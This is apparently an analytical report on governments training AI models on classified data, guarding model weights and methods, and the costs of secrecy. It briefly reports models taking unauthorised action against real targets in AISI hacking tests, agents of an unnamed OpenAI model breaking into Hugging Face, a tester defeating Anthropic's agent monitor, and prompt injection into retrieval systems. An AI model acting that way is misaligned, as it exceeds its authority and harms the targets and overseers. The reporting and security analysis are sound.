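A model can reproduce its training data, as OLMo 2 did, so an agency that trained one on secret files would have to keep the weights as secret as the most sensitive document in the training set.

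Theft is only part of the problem, because agencies also keep secrets from their own staff. An analyst with a clearance may read only what her job requires. Brian Raymond, the chief executive of Unstructured and a former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's AI assistant had learned everything, "compartmentalization goes out the window". An Iraq specialist could ask hers for the real names of informants in Asia. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls this a catch-22, because a model that has learned enough to be useful has also learned too much.

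An agency could train a separate model for each group of readers, but the number of models grows quickly. With ten compartments of secrets, there are 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, possible combinations that a person might be cleared to read. It would cost less to train one small add-on to a shared model for each compartment and load only those that a user is cleared for. But add-ons trained separately don't always work well together, which matters because the main reason to train on secrets is to connect facts from different compartments.

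Retrieval avoids most of this because the software checks permissions before it searches, which is probably why it has spread widely. About 14,000 teams in 27 US government agencies subscribe to Ask Sage alone, according to German. Retrieval has its own risks. In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) name prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text the model will read. They argue for running models on networks with no outside connection. This makes it harder to send secrets out, but it wouldn't stop a planted document from misleading the model.

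Isolation isn't a complete defence either. A US official said Anthropic's Mythos had identified weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours during a test, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but by the official's account the model found flaws and may not have exploited them in that time. In either version, a model trained on classified data would sit on networks with weaknesses that a commercial company's model could find.

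A thief who got into such a network might take the training archive rather than the model. The ten-billion-token archive would be roughly 40 gigabytes as plain text, while Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes and would reveal only fragments of the archive. The weights would be the better target only if the agency had trained them on compartments it stores on separate systems, because the model would then combine in one place material the agency had deliberately kept apart.

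### Does special data make a better model?

Developers have measured this in medicine, finance and current affairs, and most of the results favour general models that can look things up. Ovadia and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested models with seven billion weights on 910 multiple-choice questions about events after the models' training. Mistral's model got about 48 per cent right without help. Continued training on the relevant articles raised this to only 50 per cent, and training on many paraphrases of each article raised it to 59. Letting the model look the articles up instead raised it to nearly 88 per cent.

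These models were small, and questions about single facts suit retrieval. A large model trained on a huge archive might do much better, especially on questions that no single document answers. But an agency whose analysts mainly want to know what the files contain has little reason to train a model on them.

BloombergGPT shows that a specialised model's advantage can be short-lived. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a model with 50 billion weights on 363 billion tokens of financial text and a similar amount of general text. It beat general open models, including larger ones, on most public financial tests. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with OpenAI's models a few months later. On questions about companies' financial reports, BloombergGPT answered 43 per cent correctly, while GPT-4,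 a general model, answered 76 per cent correctly. BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out names of people and companies.

Medicine gives a similar result. Google's Med-PaLM 2, tuned on medical data, scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft got 90.2 per cent from GPT-4 without tuning it on medical data. They gave it worked examples similar to each question, let it reason at length, and chose the most common of several answers.

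These cases don't settle whether training on secret data helps. A general model has already read a great deal about finance and medicine, which have large public literatures, but much less about, say, the sound of a particular submarine. GPT-4 was also probably far larger than BloombergGPT, so some of its advantage came from scale. For an agency, the relevant comparison is the same model with and without the special training, and in most fields that training helps. But the agency then has to keep up with newer general models.

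### Starting again with each new model

An agency trains its special version on one base model, and the developer soon releases a better one. By Epoch AI's measure, the best general model gains 14 points a year. If an agency took six months to train and approve its version, the special training would have to add more than 7 points for that version to beat the newest general model on its first day of use. To still be ahead after another six months, it would have to add more than 14. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about 8 points.

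The index measures general skill, and a gain in one narrow task can easily be larger than that. An agency can also reuse its fine-tuning examples and graders to train the next base model, paying again only for the computing. The examples and results therefore remain useful after each tuned model goes out of date.

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace Claude in a hurry. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its own systems moved to other models. By 10 September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. He told Vincent and other reporters that soldiers on Palantir's Maven platform preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster than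 both. Michael was defending his own department's decision, so his account isn't independent evidence of the models' quality.

The Pentagon probably switched models quickly in part because the models had learned nothing from secret files. The documents stayed where they were, and the Pentagon gave a different model access to them. If it had spent a year training Claude on its archive, it would have lost that work, since Anthropic owned the weights. Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never rely on one model, because the leading model may change every month. Each additional model makes training on classified data more expensive.

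### What open weights make possible

A government can tune an open-weight model without the developer's consent or help. Dahlgren (2024) explains in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* why the Pentagon might want to do this. A contractor could modify an open model with classified information on the Pentagon's own machines, and nobody would have to certify the original developer. If the contractor did poor work, another could take over, because both would have the weights.

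Dahlgren compares this with the market for military hardware. When the US Army chose a supplier for its next assault aircraft, a programme worth nearly $70 billion, it turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower, partly because that bidder offered incomplete access to the technical data needed for maintenance. Dahlgren calls his evidence preliminary and measures no gains, but the quarrel with Anthropic two years later involved the kind of dependence he had warned about. The Pentagon's agreements for classified networks now include Nvidia's open Nemotron models. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains that the Pentagon can inspect such models and adapt them to particular uses.

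Other states can do the same with American models, and China's military researchers have tried. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six researchers, some of them from institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT from a Llama model with 13 billion weights. They wanted it to collect and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. They wrote that it outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this. They trained it on 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta executive called a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens used to train modern models.

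Meta said the Chinese team had used an old version of its model without permission. ChatBIT was probably a weak tool, even for 2024, and it is better evidence that this kind of work is easy to start than that it produces good results. Outsiders know about it only because the researchers published a paper, and an agency with serious plans would have no reason to publish one.

Public projects show how many governments can tune a model. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* uses a CNAS index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China up to January 2026. Of the 40 national language-model projects that disclose their approach, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and 4 do both. Those that start from an open model name 36 base models, counting repeats. Fourteen are Meta's Llama, seven come from the French company Mistral, six are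 Google's Gemma and five are Alibaba's Qwen. The projects include Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Taiwan's TAIDE, both built on Llama, and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, built on Qwen.

Most of these governments want a chatbot that speaks the national language well, and 43 of the 50 model projects in the index have published their weights or promised to. Oman's Moein, which is for internal government use, is one of three that are clearly closed. A secret project wouldn't appear in such an index. The figures do show that dozens of countries have engineers who can take a foreign model and train it further on their own material, which is most of what an intelligence agency would need.

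These countries depend on someone publishing the next base model. Without one, an agency could keep adding to its archive but would have to work on it with an ageing model.

### Capability or knowledge?

For most purposes, secret data is useful for the knowledge it contains, which a model can retrieve without being trained on the data. A model with access to an agency's files can answer questions that no public model can, but the files don't make it better at reasoning or writing code. Open weights don't remove the advantage of having the files, because they don't contain them. They do make the files easier to use, since a country with good spies and no AI industry can now search its own archive with a model only months behind the best.

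The advantage is also older than AI. Agencies have always had secrets that their rivals lacked, and a model mainly makes those secrets quicker to search. The United States could gain more than most countries, because American companies will install their newest closed models on the government's isolated networks. It can then search its files with a model several months ahead of the one a rival downloads, but that lead is the same gap between closed and open models as before and doesn't depend on the data.

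Training on classified data adds real capability mainly where a state has many labeled examples that nobody else can collect, such as sonar recordings matched to known submarines or satellite images matched to what was on the ground. A rival couldn't get these skills by downloading a better general model, though it could build up its own labeled examples. The skills are narrow, and older image-recognition systems already have some of them.

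Nobody has published a test of how much a large language model gains from secret training data. The Pentagon's planned trial with commercial satellite pictures could provide one without exposing secrets, if it compared two copies of a model, one trained on the pictures and records and one that could only look up the same material.

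## Can a state keep its lead secret, and what does secrecy cost?

A state with a better model keeps its lead only until a rival steals the weights, learns how to make similar ones, or studies the model's answers to copy what it does. A rival can do any of these even if nobody publishes anything. A state can make them all harder, but the protections slow its researchers down and keep out people who would have improved the model.

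### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), introduced the five-level security scale on which OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly reach level 3 at best. The RAND team interviewed 32 specialists from government, security firms and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described the defences that could probably stop each class.

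| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | A typical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Strong passwords and encrypted disks |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on a few monitored systems |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
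| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection |

Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the file is huge and few people need direct access to it. Researchers can test a model without the file by sending it text and reading the replies. A company can therefore keep the weights in a few guarded places and limit how fast data leaves those places.

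If the hardware limits data leaving the building to 100 kilobytes a second, about 25,000 tokens of text can leave each second. That is enough for roughly 200 people using a model at 118 tokens a second each, the speed vLLM's developers first reached with Kimi K3. At 100 kilobytes a second, a model file the size of Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes, would take 180 days to get out, and by then an open-weight model might have caught up. A commercial service with a hundred times as many users would need a hundred times the capacity, which could let the same file out in under two days.

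Some of RAND's specialists thought such limits extremely useful, while others expected them to fail and get in the way of ordinary work. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that a state project would need security no AI developer has ever had. A level-5 attacker might have more than 1,000 staff, with hackers attacking the network while spies recruit employees and other specialists tamper with equipment. After Edward Snowden leaked its files, even the NSA had to start treating every employee as a possible risk and requiring two people to approve sensitive decisions.

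The argument is stronger for companies than for governments, which already keep Top Secret files on isolated networks. The new difficulty is protecting a model that runs on thousands of chips and serves paying customers. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody can yet connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't steal its weights. In 2024 RAND judged that security level 5 was not yet possible. A project that serves only a few agencies avoids part of the problem by staying offline, as OpenAI's o3 does at Los Alamos.

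### Progress since 2024

In a May 2025 conference talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were between security levels 2 and 3 (Thiergart 2025). She leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists who want companies to be able to reach level 5.

The companies don't seem to have moved far since then. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that its defences aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers with new methods of attack, and that no leading developer meets that standard, according to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In December Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not even fully" at level 3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems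 vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. These are informal judgements, but Anthropic had no commercial reason to understate its own security.

Work on standards has moved faster. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is a first draft of what level 5 would require. It describes an isolated network for developing, training and using models, with smaller "weight enclaves" inside it that run only tested and approved code. Each enclave must stay in one facility, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media. These rules could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

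The US government is working on standards too. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop whose agenda lists talks on a RAND standard for level 3, the level-5 draft and a framework from CAISI (NIST, 2026). NIST then released its own draft recommendations for AI data centres (Wiley, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026). Existing standards rarely require enough protection against eavesdropping on equipment's electromagnetic signals, except in classified buildings, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

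The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put security level 5 in place within six months of deciding to. Open-weight models also take about six months to catch up on general work. A state that tightened security only after it had a valuable model could use up most of its lead getting ready.

Thiergart argues that American companies have reason to maintain security even if Chinese developers publish comparable weights and leave them no lead to protect, because a rival could sabotage a training run. She fears that once AI systems do most AI research, a few weeks lost to tampering might be impossible to make up.

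### Ideas that fit in a sentence

Limiting outgoing data doesn't protect an idea that an employee can remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask four questions about each training method: how complicated it is, how many people need it, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can detect it. The Transformer is hard to keep secret because it is so simple. Specialists at RAND's workshop said an idea that compact could leak through an overheard phone call.

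A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to leaked remarks in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A method that halved the computing needed would let 16,000 chips do the work of 32,000, still far short of the 200,000 he said he needed.

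Every additional person who knows a method makes it harder to keep. Suppose each person has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of passing it to a rival, on purpose or by accident. If those chances are independent, the probability that the secret lasts *t* years among *n* people is

(1 − 0.005)ⁿᵗ.

| People who know the method | Stays secret for 7 months | Stays secret for 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 92% | 74% |
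| 300 | 42% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5% | Less than 0.01% |

The 0.5 per cent is an assumption, and leaks aren't independent, since one well-placed spy may learn several secrets. The table still shows why Aschenbrenner wants only dozens of people to know the details of a breakthrough, and why a state can preserve a seven-month lead much more easily than it can stay ahead for years.

Organisations limit the number of people who know a secret by dividing work into compartments. At level 2 of the scale for methods, researchers share sensitive work only with teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal lists of who may know what. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments so that even a system administrator in one can't read files in another. At level 5, some staff might live on site, and nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this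 restriction to one compartment would be particularly hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

### What a model's answers give away

A rival with access to a model can distil it without stealing anything from the developer's computers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI suggested in their September advisory that companies vary their models' answers, limit the reasoning the models show, and send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. A company that wrongly suspected an ordinary customer would be selling that customer a worse product.

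Anthropic uses a small model to paraphrase some of the text that Fable 5 writes between steps of a task, so that rivals collect less of Fable 5's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the altered text gained clearly less skill at programming and hacking than models trained on the original, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls these defences "not yet highly robust". It also expects stealing model weights to become more attractive as it closes the easier ways of copying its models.

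Restricting access helps only if it keeps unapproved people out. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they never reached the weights.

If a project had no outside users, rivals could not collect its model's answers. But the project would still have to use the model for something, and an unusually skilled attack on a foreign network could reveal that the model exists. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's unnamed model this way, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

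### Slower research and fewer recruits

Estimates of how much secrecy slows research are guesses. Aschenbrenner thinks a country could keep 90 per cent of its research speed, while Thiergart calls the loss of productivity from the strictest government-style compartments "prohibitive". Rosen expects that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow development. At RAND's workshop on protecting methods, the specialists who wanted strict measures mostly accepted that these would be very burdensome, and their critics mostly accepted that the measures were needed. They disagreed about whether protecting particular secrets justified the burden.

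The earlier formula for a growing lead implies that secrecy extends a lead only if it slows the rival more than the leader. If secrecy slows the leader to 90 per cent of its normal speed and doesn't slow the rival, the leader loses 1.2 months of its lead each year. At 70 per cent, a four-month lead disappears in about thirteen months. But if leaks and copied answers had supplied a quarter of the rival's progress and secrecy stops them, the rival moves at 75 per cent of its old speed, and a leader at 90 per cent gains 1.8 months a year.

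The pool of recruits would also shrink. AI Frontiers estimates that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, based on where they took their first degrees. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the share with Chinese first degrees above half. Many may now be citizens of other countries, so not all would fail an American security check. But a check can take months or years, and a recruit who waited a year would arrive after a seven-month lead had ended.

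Some researchers would refuse secret work. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up rather than live in rural North Dakota. The wartime Manhattan Project had less competition for its staff. Thiergart and her colleagues propose a private vetting system with five grades, in which people with more sensitive access face closer checks and monitoring, but they don't know whether it would be enough without the government's help.

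### Testers, customers and feedback

Outside testers find things that developers miss. Early in 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. In July AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, the models took unauthorised action against real targets. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from models acting against their developers' wishes, from "very low" to "low", mainly because of that test.

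A secret American project would be unlikely to give a British institute access to its best model. It could use American testers with security clearances, but there would be fewer of them, and they would find it harder to publish an unwelcome result. Public pressure, however, is for more outside access. In December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for companies to give independent evaluators access to their internal systems, Daily Sabah reported.

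Lost sales matter because customers pay for the chips. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, roughly 900 times the combined maximum value of the Pentagon's four 2025 contracts with AI developers. A government could spend much more than it does, but it would be replacing private money that it now benefits from for free.

The Chinese companies show that a developer can stay close to the frontier for a while without much revenue. 80,000 Hours estimates that the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Nathan Lambert expects the open-weight developers among them to run into funding trouble, which would show up in their models three to nine months later (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026).

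Lambert also thinks wide use has become more valuable for training, because people now give agents real problems from their jobs and a company can use their reactions as a reward in reinforcement learning. He calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate open ones, but he offers no measurement. Open-weight developers get little feedback from downloaded copies, yet they haven't fallen steadily further behind. That is only weak evidence against a large effect, because they also run their own services and may distil models that have already learned from millions of users.

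Anthropic's spending on paid feedback is a better sign of how much it values human reactions. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors had about 133 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic relied on the vendors to vet these workers. A secret project would have to vet tens of thousands of people itself, manage with far fewer, or have another model give the feedback.

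### A small secret programme beside open companies

A state could try to avoid most of these drawbacks by leaving the companies alone. They would keep hiring foreigners, selling models and inviting testers, while a small team with clearances copied their newest weights to isolated machines and improved them in secret. Nevo's account of level 5 gives this plan some support. He told AI Frontiers that most staff at an AI company never need to read the weights of its best model, so the harshest rules would apply only to small groups.

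Companies already withhold some models for their own reasons. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, including one it calls Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). This shows that a developer can withhold some models while selling others, but not that the withheld models are safe from spies.

Using commercial weights is also the plan's main weakness. If the company supplying them is at level 3 or below, a capable rival may already have the same weights, in which case the state's margin over that rival is only what the secret team has added. Against a terrorist group or a small state that can't break into the company, the margin is the company's whole lead plus what the team has added. The programme would be much better at keeping the state ahead of weak rivals than ahead of China.

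The team can stay small only if its additions to the model are narrow. A few dozen people can fine-tune a model for hacking or train it on sonar recordings, but finding a better general training method takes large experiments, many chips and researchers who know one another's work. The level-5 draft reflects this by including model development in its isolated network, along with the rooms that hold the weights. That network could include offices in San Francisco. Nevo was talking about people who handle the weights, and protecting methods would involve many more.

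The secret team could read everything the companies publish, but it couldn't tell them about a better method without risking a leak. If the method halved the computing power needed for training, every American company would keep using twice as much as necessary until it found the method itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, so a state would have to guess which ones were worth keeping secret.

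The division would be hardest to maintain if AI systems did most AI research. Thiergart and colleagues name a company close to that point as a main use for level 5, because most of a model's value would then come from running it inside the company. Such a company would lose less by giving up customers and their feedback, but it would have to move all its research into the secured environment.
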